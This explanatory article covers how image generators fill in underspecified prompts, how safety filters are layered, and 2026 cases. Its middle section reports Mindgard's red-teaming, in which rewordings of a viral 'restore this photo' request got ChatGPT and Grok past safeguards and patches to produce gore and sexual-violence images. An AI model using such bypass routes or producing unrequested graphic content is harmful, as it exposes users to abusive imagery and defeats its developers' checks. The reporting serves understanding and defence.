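# Disturbing and absurd pictures from AI image generators, and the gap between written and enforced content policy

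## How image generators fill in a prompt and where content rules are applied

An AI image generator is a model that produces a picture from a prompt, which can be text, an uploaded picture, or both. Most people encounter image generators in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, but anyone with a suitable computer can run openly published models at home. The companies behind these products publish rules on what users may make, which typically forbid explicit sexual pictures, hate speech and harassment, among other things. Even so, since 2022 the generators have sometimes produced gruesome, sexual, mocking or bizarre pictures in response to ordinary requests.

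In June 2026, people asked ChatGPT and Gemini to restore a photograph without supplying a usable one. Both chatbots invented scenes instead of saying there was nothing to restore. Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* reported results that ranged from odd to disgusting. The request broke no rule. This section explains why a generator produces such a picture and why its maker's rules don't prevent it.

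### From captioned pictures to a new picture

Developers start with an enormous collection of pictures, each paired with a caption, and train a network to connect the two. *Mage-Flow* (2026), a technical report on one such model, describes a collection of roughly 10 billion pairs, of which about 1.3 billion remained after filtering. Developers often replace the original captions. For *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026), researchers removed pictures that were too small, unattractive, unclear or unsafe, then had another model write a new caption for each remaining picture, averaging about 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A generator trained this way learns from captions that describe nearly everything in view, but a user may type only five words. Mage-Flow's developers used captions of several lengths so that their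 model would follow short prompts as well as long ones, but a short caption still contains far less information than its picture.

Many image generators work by diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a clean picture x₀, giving x = x₀ + σε, where ε is the noise and σ sets its strength. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and learns to estimate the clean picture. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, gives the rule that turns these estimates into new pictures. If D is the network's estimate, (D − x)/σ² is the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable. The generator starts from pure noise, moves a little way in that direction, lowers σ, and repeats until no noise remains. The network receives the user's text at every step, which shifts its estimate towards pictures that fit the text. Large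 systems save computation by doing all this in latent space, the model's internal numerical representation of pictures, in which similar pictures lie close together. A decoder then converts the result into pixels.

The broad outlines of a picture settle early. Khilar tested this on a model that makes tiny pictures of ten kinds of thing, pausing 320 half-finished pictures at 12 noise levels and restarting each 12 times to see what came out. Whether a picture would show a vehicle or an animal was settled earlier than which animal it would show, when the noise level was about twice as high. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) studied a much larger generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, running it for 28 steps. They trained a language model to read the generator's internal activity partway through and answer questions about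 the final picture, including details the prompt never mentioned, such as what colour a letter would be when the prompt asked only for a capital A. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while textures, clothing, hair and colours became readable later. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that poor readings at an early step could also mean that the language model failed to extract information that was there.

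They also found that the prompt's direct contribution shrank in the later steps, as the generator relied more on the picture so far. So if the early steps happen to lay out a slumped figure in a dark room, the later ones will presumably mostly add details such as skin and cloth to the figure.

The other main method is autoregressive generation, which produces a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. The model divides the picture into tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and predicts each from the prompt and the tokens before it:

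p(picture | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | t₁, prompt) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂, prompt) × …

Some systems combine the two methods. In *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025), an autoregressive model predicts 729 tokens for a 384 × 384 pixel picture, and a diffusion model then renders the picture from the first model's internal state. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the company's older DALL·E generators, which used diffusion, with the autoregressive generator it built into ChatGPT in March 2025. In a chat model, the picture can depend on the earlier conversation and uploaded pictures as well as the last message, according to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025).

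### What the prompt leaves open

Both methods do the same job, which Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, sum up in its classical form as sampling a plausible-looking picture for a given prompt. Sampling means a random draw in which likelier pictures come up more often. If d stands for all the details that the prompt leaves open, then

p(picture | prompt) = Σ_d p(d | prompt) × p(picture | prompt, d)

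The user chooses the prompt, and p(d | prompt), the probability of each way of filling in the rest, comes mostly from patterns in the training data. Developers usually then adjust these probabilities by training the model further on pictures that people preferred. But sampling a picture does not include a check on whether this particular user would welcome it or whether the request made sense.

An underspecified prompt leaves much of the picture open, so the model must supply the rest. For example, "a doctor at work" specifies only an occupation and that the doctor is working. It leaves open the doctor's sex, age, race and clothes; whether there is a patient, and in what condition; whether the place is a clinic, an operating theatre or a battlefield; what the doctor is doing and how well it is going; the century, the light, the camera angle and the mood; and whether the result is a photograph,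 a cartoon or an oil painting. A picture that shows the doctor's face has to give the doctor an apparent age, even though the prompt doesn't mention one.

The generator's choices are usually dull. In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) give the example of the prompt "a doctor", which keeps producing a man in a white coat. They sort such additions into objects, attributes and relations. A generator may add oranges to a bowl of apples, for example, or show a man walking a dog on a leash when the prompt mentions only a man and a dog. These examples are illustrations, not measurements, but OpenAI measured something similar in its 2025 tests by running underspecified prompts about single people twenty times each. The new generator in ChatGPT depicted men 79 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for DALL·E 3, and for more than half of the prompts all twenty pictures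 showed the same gender.

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied where in an image generator the details missing from a prompt are decided. They had Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, make pictures from vague prompts such as "a photo of a person". They labelled the results with a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) and checked which layers of the generator best predicted the label. The layers in which parts of the picture influence one another did better than the layers through which the text enters. Adjusting only two to four of the better layers brought the gender balance much nearer to the researchers' target, cutting their measure of the discrepancy from 0.564 to 0.087. These results suggest that unstated details are decided largely in the layers that compose the picture, which makes them hard to control by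 checking the prompt's wording.

The prompt "a doctor at work" could produce a picture of an amputation, since doctors do amputate limbs. It could also produce something like a war photograph, a horror-film still or a cruel caricature, since the web contains those too. Such results are unlikely, so an underspecified prompt tends to produce monotonous pictures and occasionally a shocking one.

### Prompt rewriting

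An image generator may not receive the user's original wording. In prompt rewriting, a language model first expands or alters the request. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for software developers, explains that the chat model does this automatically. In its example, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The rewritten prompt clarifies that the otter is wearing the scarf. It also adds a mood the user did not specify, describing both animals as "cute and friendly" and the style as "warm, heartwarming".

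Prompts are rewritten partly because image generators are trained on long captions, while users' requests are short. *Lens* (2026), a paper on training image generators efficiently, includes the instructions for its rewriter, a language model. The rewriter may add "reasonable visual details" that help make the picture concrete and coherent, but it must not introduce important new objects or change the meaning. The instructions leave the language model to decide what counts as reasonable or important. Some products do more than add a sentence or two. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the thinking mode that OpenAI introduced in April 2026 uses reasoning and web searches to turn a basic prompt into a detailed final picture.

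The step that rewrites a prompt can also apply content rules. Until DALL·E 3 was retired in March 2026, Microsoft offered it to developers with prompt rewriting that they could not switch off. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives the example of a request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline, to which the rewriter added a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. The same step added guidance meant to steer requests away from public figures, trademarked characters, violence and sexual content.

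Microsoft and OpenAI both return the rewritten prompt in a data field, but an application built on either service need not display it. Google's rewriter is on by default for several versions of its Imagen generator, and according to Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, the service returns the new text only if the original prompt is shorter than 30 words. A user who gets a shocking picture may therefore never have seen the prompt that produced it, and has no easy way to tell whether the rewriter or the image generator caused the problem.

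### Where the rules act

The safety stack is the sequence of checks that a request and its picture pass through before the user sees a result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the company's current stack. Content rules also apply before the stack, when developers select the training data, and after it, when the company reviews what people have done with the product.

OpenAI uses classifiers to exclude or reduce harmful and sensitive material in its training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how well such filtering works. They trained the same generator repeatedly on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures, from none to 9.6 percent. Each version then made 10,000 pictures, nine-tenths of them from prompts designed to draw out unsafe content. A classifier judged 26.4 percent of the results unsafe when 9.6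 percent of the training pictures were unsafe, and 16.6 percent when none were. When the researchers removed every training picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6 percent of the results were still judged unsafe. They suspect that the model can combine individually harmless elements into unsafe scenes.

More surprisingly, about 1 percent of the pictures from the 1,000 harmless prompts were classified as unsafe, whatever the training data had contained. The pictures came from a fairly small research model and were not filtered before classification, and some of that 1 percent may be classifier error. Still, the result suggests that cleaner training data does more to hinder people who are trying to get forbidden pictures than to protect people who get them by accident.

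The first check on a live request happens before it reaches the image generator. In 2025 the chat model made this check and could decline to start the image tool. For Images 2.5, OpenAI says language models check the request against its policy and refuse it if it breaks a rule.

The prompt filter then checks the request before a picture is generated. For this, OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, a separate model that it trained on its content policies. The model examines the text and any uploaded pictures together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can combine to produce a malicious edit. If it finds a violation, generation stops. The output filter, the last check before display, uses the same model to examine the finished picture and block it if it breaks the rules.

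A prompt filter can assess what the user wrote, and perhaps infer the user's purpose, but it can't check details that the generator hasn't added yet. Any sensible prompt filter will rightly allow "a doctor at work", so if the generator then produces a flayed patient, only the output filter can block the picture. Other pictures look innocent until someone reads the prompt. In its tests of Images 2.0, OpenAI found that prompt checks and picture checks each caught violations that the other had missed.

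Some review happens after the user has received the picture. OpenAI describes this most fully for biological weapons. Automated systems and human reviewers search past conversations for patterns of misuse, and the company suspends some of the accounts involved. OpenAI also adds provenance data and an invisible watermark to its pictures, which help people establish later where a picture came from. These measures don't help a user who has already seen something horrible, but they can help the company find and fix faults in the earlier checks.

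Google's platform for developers has a similar arrangement, in which the model can refuse a request and separate filters check the prompt and the resulting image. Google's documentation, which is unusually specific, lists categories for sexual, violent and hateful material under both filters, but applies the "toxic", "vulgar" and "dangerous" categories only to the prompt. The output filter could therefore stop a mocking or crude picture produced from a polite prompt only if the picture fell under another category.

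### Written policy and enforced policy

A company's written policy is its published rules on what people may use the image generator to produce. Its enforced policy is what the generator actually produces or refuses, given its training, filters and settings.

The written policy mostly addresses users. Google's is a few lines long and lists prohibited uses, including hate speech, harassment and sexually explicit material, that all users must avoid. Such a list fits cases where a user wants forbidden content better than cases where a user wants a photograph restored and the generator produces something horrifying that the user didn't ask for.

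Enforcement depends on many small technical decisions, so it can vary even when the written policy stays the same. Developers who build on Google's platform choose some of the filter settings, so two products with the same generator and published rules can block different things. Vague rules widen the gap between written and enforced policy. In 2025 OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional settings but aimed to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence "in certain contexts". A filter has to apply that phrase by either allowing or blocking each picture. OpenAI said that during development it had used a reasoning model to find ambiguities in its policies.

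Written and enforced policy differ in three main ways. The simplest is that the filters let through a picture that a rule forbids. Every filter makes some errors. When OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with deliberately hostile prompts, roughly one in a hundred still produced a forbidden picture that the system would have shown. In principle, the remedy is a better filter.

An unforeseen use is harder to fix because no rule covers it, so the filters have nothing to enforce. Policies list harms such as gore and hate, but they usually do not address a generator inventing a disturbing stranger when someone forgets to attach a file. A picture can also be deeply unpleasant without belonging to any forbidden category. One odd request can produce both problems. Most of the pictures Android Authority got from Gemini were strange but fairly harmless, while one was bad enough that the site declined to publish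 it.

In the remaining case, a safeguard mistakenly blocks or distorts something that the written policy allows. Refusing a permitted request is called over-refusal, and *OVERT* (2025) measures it with 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky. Tightening one check can make this worse. When OpenAI added refusals by the chat model to its other filters in 2025, violations in its tests with hostile testers became slightly rarer, but over-refusals became considerably more common. Distortion is less visible than refusal because the user still gets a picture. A prompt rewriter with instructions to make pictures of people more varied may also change people whose appearance the request had already determined. OpenAI tests for this with subjects such as America's founding fathers. In 2025, the people in the pictures matched expectations 92 percent of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97 percent with the newer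 generator.

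## ChatGPT and the missing photograph, 2026

The missing-photograph episode began as a joke that broke no rule, but it led to pictures that OpenAI's rules forbid. Android Authority traced it to a post on X by Kris Kashtanova, apparently from early May 2026, about what ChatGPT did when someone asked it to restore a photograph but attached nothing. The short, polite request apologised for what the photograph showed, discouraged questions and asked for a picture. People who tried it posted their results in reply, and many were strange or frightening.

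By 8 June the technology press was covering the joke. TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026), an article from Taiwan, described the invented photographs as grotesque and surreal. One showed a naked man with the head of a fish.

Android Authority published its own tests the same day. When the site's writer made the request without attaching a file, ChatGPT correctly replied that there was no picture, and it repeated this when the writer insisted that there was one. When the writer uploaded a plain white picture and asked for a restoration, ChatGPT invented scenes, all slightly abnormal and some disgusting. Gemini sensibly returned the white picture unchanged, but it invented one scene after another when the writer attached nothing. The site declined to publish the third because it seemed "to border on the illegal".

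### Mindgard's findings and OpenAI's response

Mindgard, a British company, had noticed the request a month earlier. It does red-teaming, which means trying to make an AI system break its own rules so that the developer can fix the weakness. According to its July post, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, Mindgard examined the viral request in early May and found that changing a word or two was enough to turn creepy pictures into scenes of torture, sexual abuse and killing.

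The researchers sent their findings to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the request, but they found the block easy to get around. In mid-June they told the BBC, and the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished the BBC's article. The BBC did not print the researchers' wording, but its reporters looked at some of the results and saw how the researchers had prompted ChatGPT.

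One picture showed a man with a large head injury. Another showed a dead young woman with blood over her face and body, and Mindgard thought details of the scene suggested sexual violence. A third showed a frightened young woman, bound and gagged, in a bare and dirty room. Others contained nudity and sexual poses. All the people were invented, and all appeared to be adults. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, said the pictures had left him "shaken, and in tears".

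OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it, telling the broadcaster that it had investigated the trend and introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) places this reply after 22 June, but InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) had already reported it on 18 June. The researchers responded that further small changes to the wording still produced disturbing pictures. Graphic Online, which also carried the BBC's article, showed a redacted picture that Mindgard had made after OpenAI said it had dealt with the prompt.

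Much the same had happened in February, when Mindgard described a different technique for making ChatGPT produce nude pictures, including fakes with real people's faces. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem too, and the researchers then showed the BBC a new picture they had made another way.

In July Mindgard wrote that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix to the photograph problem, because a follow-up audit had found that minor variations of the request still worked. It also said the request worked on other companies' models, including Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Mindgard had reported the Grok problem on 12 June and again received an automated reply. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the researchers could still get such pictures from Grok the weekend before publication. Grok refused every time Axios tried, which Mindgard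 explained by saying that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

### Which model made the pictures

The BBC said the system was GPT-5.4 and called it the latest public version of ChatGPT, while InternetUA called it the second most recent. GPT-5.4 is the chat model, which reads messages and writes replies. A separate tool makes the pictures. The image tool involved was probably OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, since that version was released in April 2026. Its system card treats the image generator as a tool that receives its own text and picture inputs and has its own checks.

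The chat model writes the prompt and the image generator fills in the details the prompt leaves out, so blaming "GPT-5.4" for the pictures treats two systems as one. The chat model was wrong to call the image generator when it had nothing to restore, but the reports don't establish whether the violence came from the chat model's prompt or from details the image generator added.

### Why the systems drew anything at all

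The viral request discouraged the natural reply to a forgotten attachment, which is to say that it is missing. TechNews described versions that told ChatGPT to fix the photograph without asking questions or requesting another upload. Android Authority's writer also suspected the combination of telling ChatGPT to create a picture and telling it not to ask questions. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so a model told not to ask about the file has two poor options, disobeying or producing something anyway.

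This explanation is plausible, but Android Authority's tests show that it is incomplete. ChatGPT told the site's writer that the file was missing, although other users had received pictures in the same situation. The difference could be due to chance, since a chat model samples its replies just as an image generator samples its pictures, or to the partial block that Mindgard thinks OpenAI had already put in place.

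The blank white picture presumably worked on ChatGPT because the chat model went ahead once it had a file, even though the file was blank. The image tool then received a picture with no content and an instruction to recover the content. Gemini, by contrast, seems to have edited faithfully enough to leave a white picture white, but it did not reliably detect that there was nothing to edit.

When the writer asked ChatGPT what had happened, it replied that the result was "a hallucinated scene" and agreed that it should have said there was nothing to recover. This description is accurate, but it is weak evidence about the cause. A chat model writes such explanations afterward, based on the conversation, and it would probably have agreed just as readily with a different criticism.

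### Why some of the pictures were horrible

A ban on questions explains why a picture appeared, but it does nothing to explain a murdered woman. For that, the most obvious candidate is the apology. People seldom apologise for a photograph of a birthday party, so an apology hints that the missing photograph shows something unpleasant. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong such a hint can be. Suppose that one in 1,000 photographs sent for restoration is shocking, that people apologise for half of the shocking ones, and that they apologise for one in 500 of the others. Then

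P(shocking | apology) = (0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.002 × 0.999) ≈ 0.20

The apology has raised the chance from one in 1,000 to one in five. The chat model and the image generator both learned from human text and captions in which apologies and warnings tend to accompany certain kinds of picture. So their probabilities for the missing details could shift in the same direction, even though neither model does this calculation.

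Mindgard's finding that a word or two made the pictures much worse supports the general idea, because it shows that the subject depended heavily on the wording. But it doesn't show how much the apology contributed, which could have been a great deal or almost nothing. An apology also has many innocent readings. Some of the people who discussed Mindgard's findings online said they would expect an embarrassing swimsuit photograph, a failed dinner or a tasteless joke. If the models' output followed the same pattern, the viral request would have produced far more ugly dinners than corpses. It may have done so, since people have little reason to share a picture of an ugly dinner.

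Nightingale attributed the picture to the training data. He wrote that ChatGPT had shown him "the darkness of some corners of latent space and training images", and that the dead woman, though unreal, must derive from a real victim or from pictures of several. It is hard to dispute that a generator that can render a convincing crime scene has learned from somewhere what blood, injuries and bad flash photography look like. But it doesn't follow that the picture derives from particular photographs of murdered women. The filtering experiment by Friedrich and colleagues suggested that a generator may be able to combine harmless parts into an unsafe scene. It could learn about blood from horror films, injuries from medical pictures and dingy rooms from property listings.

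Mindgard's best evidence on this point is its comparison with Grok. Given the same request, ChatGPT tended to produce what looked like leaked police photographs or phone footage, while Grok's violent pictures looked like horror films and its sexual ones like magazine shoots. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a professor of computing at Lancaster University, told Axios that the difference could come from each company's training data.

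It could, but the two products also differ in other ways that would affect style. The companies may have tuned their generators to very different human preferences, and the chat models may have passed different text to the image tools. The filters matter too, because a tester sees only what gets through them. If one company's output filter is good at catching staged nudity but poor at catching realistic injuries, the pictures a tester sees will lean towards realistic injuries, whatever the generator usually makes. Mindgard's post also gives no counts of how many pictures of each kind the two systems produced, so the contrast rests on Mindgard's impression of its own collection.

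The chat model may instead have described the horror in words before the image generator drew anything. ChatGPT gave some of the pictures titles, such as "Grim crime scene aftermath" for the dead woman and "abandoned in fear and restraint" for the bound one. OpenAI's products routinely rewrite prompts, so these titles could be traces of the text that the image tool received. GPT-5.4 might have inferred from the apology that the photograph showed a crime scene and then prompted the image generator to draw one. But the chat model, or some other component, could also have written the titles afterwards from the finished pictures. The rewritten prompts would show whether the horror was described before it was drawn, and OpenAI could presumably look them up for the conversations that Mindgard reported.

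Stored context might also affect the pictures. ChatGPT can draw on the earlier conversation and, depending on the settings, on information saved about the user from previous ones. A professional tester who spends the day asking for forbidden material may therefore get darker pictures than someone with a new account. There is little direct evidence for this. One person who tried the request in a private browser window reported getting only the reply that no picture was attached, but chance or OpenAI's new safeguards could explain that equally well. Stored context also can't be the whole explanation, because many people with different histories received disturbing pictures, and Gemini produced them too.

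Finally, some of the effect must come from the number of people who tried. If a request yields a horrifying picture with probability q, then n attempts yield at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1 percent, roughly the rate that Friedrich and colleagues found for harmless prompts on their unfiltered research model, a hundred attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one, and a hundred thousand attempts would produce about a thousand. A viral joke could fill a social network with alarming pictures even if its wording did nothing to make them more likely. The number of attempts would not easily explain Mindgard's results, which changed so much when a word or two changed.

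A controlled comparison could separate most of these causes, but neither Android Authority nor Mindgard reports one. An experimenter would send each version of the request many times from fresh accounts with no stored history. The versions would include or omit the apology and the ban on questions, and would come with no file, a blank file or an ordinary damaged photograph. People who did not know which version had produced each picture would then rate the results. Sending the same texts directly to the image tool would show how much the chat model had added. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a rate of 1 percent from a rate of 5 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the experimenter would need about 280 pictures for each version. Until someone publishes such figures, the most likely explanation for the original joke is the combination of the apology and the ban on questions,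 with the training data determining what the model's "shocking photograph" looks like.

### Whether the pictures were spontaneous

Garraghan told the BBC he was most worried that ChatGPT had produced gory and sexual pictures of "its own volition", in response to a request that named no subject. He called the request "perfectly innocent-looking". On this view, the episode is much worse than an ordinary filter failure, because the system produced forbidden content that the user hadn't asked for.

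Many programmers who discussed the findings online rejected this description. They argued that the prompt implied the missing photograph was shocking, so a shocking picture was a reasonable guess. Several compared the test to searching the web for gore and complaining about the results. They also pointed out that Mindgard sells security testing and profits when companies worry about their AI products. Others replied that the only hint of violence in the original request was a vague apology, and that a person who received such a message would say the attachment was missing.

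Mindgard's later writing supports the critics. In July, Mindgard described the same request as a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, and as "almost a skeleton key" for image generators. That is hard to reconcile with calling the request an innocent instruction. Mindgard also acknowledged that its version of the request was not neutral, although it still named no subject. The word "volition" is misleading too, since the same request would have produced a different picture on the next attempt.

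Mindgard's commercial interest gives readers more reason to be careful about its choice of examples and its predictions than about the facts. Reporters saw the prompt and some of the pictures, and OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and didn't tell the BBC that the pictures were fake. Garraghan told Axios that with more time a tester would find material that "will trigger police at your door". That may be true, but he offered it only as a suspicion.

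Much of the argument comes from treating Kashtanova's request and Mindgard's variants as the same thing. People who typed the original request wanted a strange picture and had no particular reason to expect a violent one. Android Authority's writer was in roughly that position when Gemini produced the picture that the site wouldn't print, so if any case was "spontaneous", it was that one. Mindgard's researchers were trying to make ChatGPT fail, and adjusted the wording until it did. Their pictures show how little pressure the safeguards could withstand, but are weaker evidence of the risk to ordinary users, since hardly anyone who forgets an attachment would phrase the message that way.

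### The rule on erotica and extreme gore

The dispute matters less for judging whether ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out what the model should do, unlike the usage rules discussed in the previous section. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The version in force in June 2026 barred the assistant from generating erotica, scenes of illegal or non-consensual sexual activity, and "extreme gore". It made exceptions for science, history, news, art and "other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". The rule covers what the assistant generates, whether or not the user explicitly asked for it.

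The picture of the dead woman covered in blood falls under this rule on almost any reading, and no exception seems to apply. The other pictures are less clear. A head injury is gore, but someone has to decide whether it is extreme. Nudity and posing may or may not amount to erotica. The picture of the bound woman contained no gore and, as the BBC described it, no sexual act, so a filter that applied the Model Spec literally might allow it. OpenAI's separate policies for users prohibit sexual violence, which comes closer to what makes that picture disturbing. Neither the Model Spec nor those policies forbid the picture of a naked man with the head of a fish, unless it counts as erotica.

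The exceptions complicate the case further, because people commonly use image generators to restore old photographs, and some of those are gruesome. A museum might want to repair a picture of a battlefield, or a family one that a grandfather took in a war. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the February 2025 version classed erotica and gore as sensitive content, which the model could transform if the user had provided it. Restoration seems to be such a transformation. If that permission still applied in 2026, a model that took the missing photograph for a real one could have treated a gruesome result as a faithful repair of the user's own material. It would have applied the rule correctly but been wrong about the facts, since the user had provided nothing and everything in the picture was new.

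OpenAI had also been considering a looser rule. InternetUA reported that in early spring, after meeting with a council of experts, the company postponed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would have allowed erotic conversations and lifted related restrictions. The stricter rule was therefore still in force when Mindgard made its pictures, and OpenAI did not argue that they were allowed.

### Which safeguard should have stopped them

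The chat model had the earliest and easiest chance to stop these pictures, because it only had to detect that there was no photograph, without recognising violence or interpreting a policy. Ordinary software can check whether a message has a file attached and, with slightly more code, whether that file is a uniform white rectangle. Running such a check before every restoration would have stopped the original joke on both ChatGPT and Gemini, preventing the harmless surreal pictures as well as the violent ones. The underlying weakness would remain, though, since someone could presumably find another request that leaves the subject open and hints at something awful.

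The prompt filter was in a worse position because it had to judge a polite request for a common service. Blocking every request that included an apology or asked for a restoration would have caused many over-refusals. OpenAI checks all the text that the image tool receives, so if GPT-5.4 wrote out a description of a crime scene, the filter let an explicit description through. If GPT-5.4 passed on only the vague request, the filter had little to detect.

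In both cases the output filter should have caught the worst pictures. Some programmers doubted that any such filter existed, because even small classifiers can recognise nudity and gore fairly well. OpenAI's documentation describes one, but as Malwarebytes pointed out, none of the documented layers stopped Mindgard's request. The filter may have made errors, which Mindgard's repeated attempts would likely have exposed. It may have had a high threshold for "extreme" gore so that news and historical pictures could pass. Or it may have applied a looser standard because the request was for a restoration. OpenAI's statement to the BBC mentions multiple layers of protection, automated systems and human review, but doesn't identify the layer that failed.

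OpenAI said its new safeguards were directed against "this type of prompt", which hints that it saw the problem as one of prompts. The BBC understood that the company was also adding measures to discourage the model from making pictures in response to such prompts. Mindgard, judging from outside the company, guessed that OpenAI had added a fairly simple classifier for the request and left the model's tendencies alone. That fits the pattern of failures, in which the known wording stopped working but close variants still worked. A filter aimed at a prompt has to cover every way of phrasing it. A better output filter would block an image of a bloodied corpse however the user had phrased the request, but it would also refuse more of the museum's battlefield photographs.

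Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, specialises in evaluating AI models and was not involved in Mindgard's research. She told the BBC that the companies face a "mountainous" task and a game of cat and mouse with people who look for ways round their protections. Other research supports her assessment. In 2025 researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system they tested.

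Android Authority asked Google and OpenAI for statements on 8 June and published its article before either replied. OpenAI released its next image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, on 8 September. In the introduction to the system card, OpenAI says the safety stack keeps the same foundations and adds safeguards for risks that emerge "as models become more capable". The missing photograph would be a poor example of such a risk, since a less capable system that returned an error would have handled it correctly.

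## Loab, repeated copies and broken bodies in Stable Diffusion

The apology in the request to restore a missing photograph may have hinted at something unpleasant, but image generators also produce disturbing pictures without such a hint. In 2022 an artist asked for the opposite of a film star and eventually got a face that seemed to belong in a horror film. In 2024 a new version of Stable Diffusion produced mangled bodies when asked for women lying on grass, and in 2025 ChatGPT distorted portraits when users asked for exact copies.

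### Guidance and negative weights

The first case depends on guidance, a technique that makes a diffusion generator follow its prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to work both with a label naming the subject, such as a breed of dog, and without one, by withholding the label from randomly chosen training examples. Developers of generators that take text prompts do the same with captions. To make a picture, the generator runs this network twice at every step and exaggerates the difference between the two results:

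ε̂ = ε(x) + s × [ε(x, p) − ε(x)]

Here x is the noisy, half-finished picture and p is the prompt. The network estimates the noise in x as ε(x, p) with the prompt and ε(x) without any text. The number s sets the guidance strength, and ε̂ is the estimate the generator uses to remove noise. If s is 0, the prompt has no effect. If s is 1, the generator uses the network's ordinary estimate for that prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect on the estimate. Ho and Salimans, who write the strength as w = s − 1, found that stronger guidance improved individual pictures but made them less varied.

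Users can also list things they don't want, in what is called a negative prompt. Desai and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*, give the formula for this, where n is the negative prompt:

ε̂ = ε(x) + s × [ε(x, p) − ε(x, n)]

Someone who wants an aeroplane standing on a runway might use "flying" as the negative prompt. Some products let users do the same thing by attaching a negative number to a word. In December 2022 Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) recommended giving "too many fingers" a weight of −1, which occasionally helped. (Stability AI is the company behind Stable Diffusion.)

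If the user supplies only a negative prompt, p is empty, so ε(x, p) is the same as ε(x) and the formula becomes

ε̂ = ε(x) − s × [ε(x, n) − ε(x)]

This is ordinary guidance with the sign of s reversed. At every step, the generator moves away from the prompt instead of towards it. In terms of probability, it favours pictures roughly in proportion to

P(x) × [P(x) / P(x | n)]ˢ

where P(x) is the probability of a picture when there is no prompt and P(x | n) is its probability when n is an ordinary prompt.

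Suppose, using invented numbers, that a generator with no prompt makes portraits 50 percent of the time, landscapes 49 percent and logos 1 percent. Given a film star's name, it makes almost 95 percent portraits, 5 percent landscapes and one logo in 10,000 images. If the user then asks for the opposite of the film star, logos make up about 16 percent of the results when s is 1, 68 percent when s is 2 and 96 percent when s is 3. Logos become so common because the film star's name makes them much rarer than usual, even though a logo is not the opposite of an actor in any ordinary sense.

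Desai and Vasconcelos found that a real generator's opposites are often just as unintuitive. When they asked Stable Diffusion for the opposite of a woman in a black dress on a red carpet, it produced a white house with a garage and a front lawn. Negative prompts can also add the thing they are meant to exclude. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) describes a case in which using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps made glasses appear in the finished picture.

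### Loab

In April 2022 the artist Steph Swanson, who posts as Supercomposite, gave an image generator the word "Brando" with a weight of −1. It returned what looked like a company logo, with a city skyline and the meaningless words "DIGITA PNTICS". According to PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'*, she wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be Marlon Brando, so she entered a description of the logo, also with a negative weight. The generator instead produced several pictures of what seemed to be the same older woman, who looked devastated and had inflamed red cheeks. IFLScience explained that the woman's name, Loab, came from lettering in the pictures that appeared to read "LOAB".

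The formula doesn't guarantee that the opposite of an opposite will lead back to the start. Swanson's second request contained only a few words about a logo, and countless things besides Marlon Brando don't look like a logo.

Swanson then used the pictures of Loab as prompts. Some generators can blend two pictures into a new one by converting each into numbers. She combined Loab with a friend's AI picture of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, adding no text, and got scenes of extreme gore. She kept blending the results with other pictures and reported that Loab usually remained recognisable. Sometimes Loab seemed to vanish, then reappeared in a later blend.

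Swanson posted the story on Twitter in September 2022, presenting it as a true horror story about a woman who "haunts every image she touches". The thread had nearly 80,000 likes by the time Pfefferkorn and Sunde examined it in *‘Haunted’ AI* (2023). People called Loab the first cryptid of latent space. A cryptid is a creature, such as Bigfoot, that people report seeing but scientists don't recognise.

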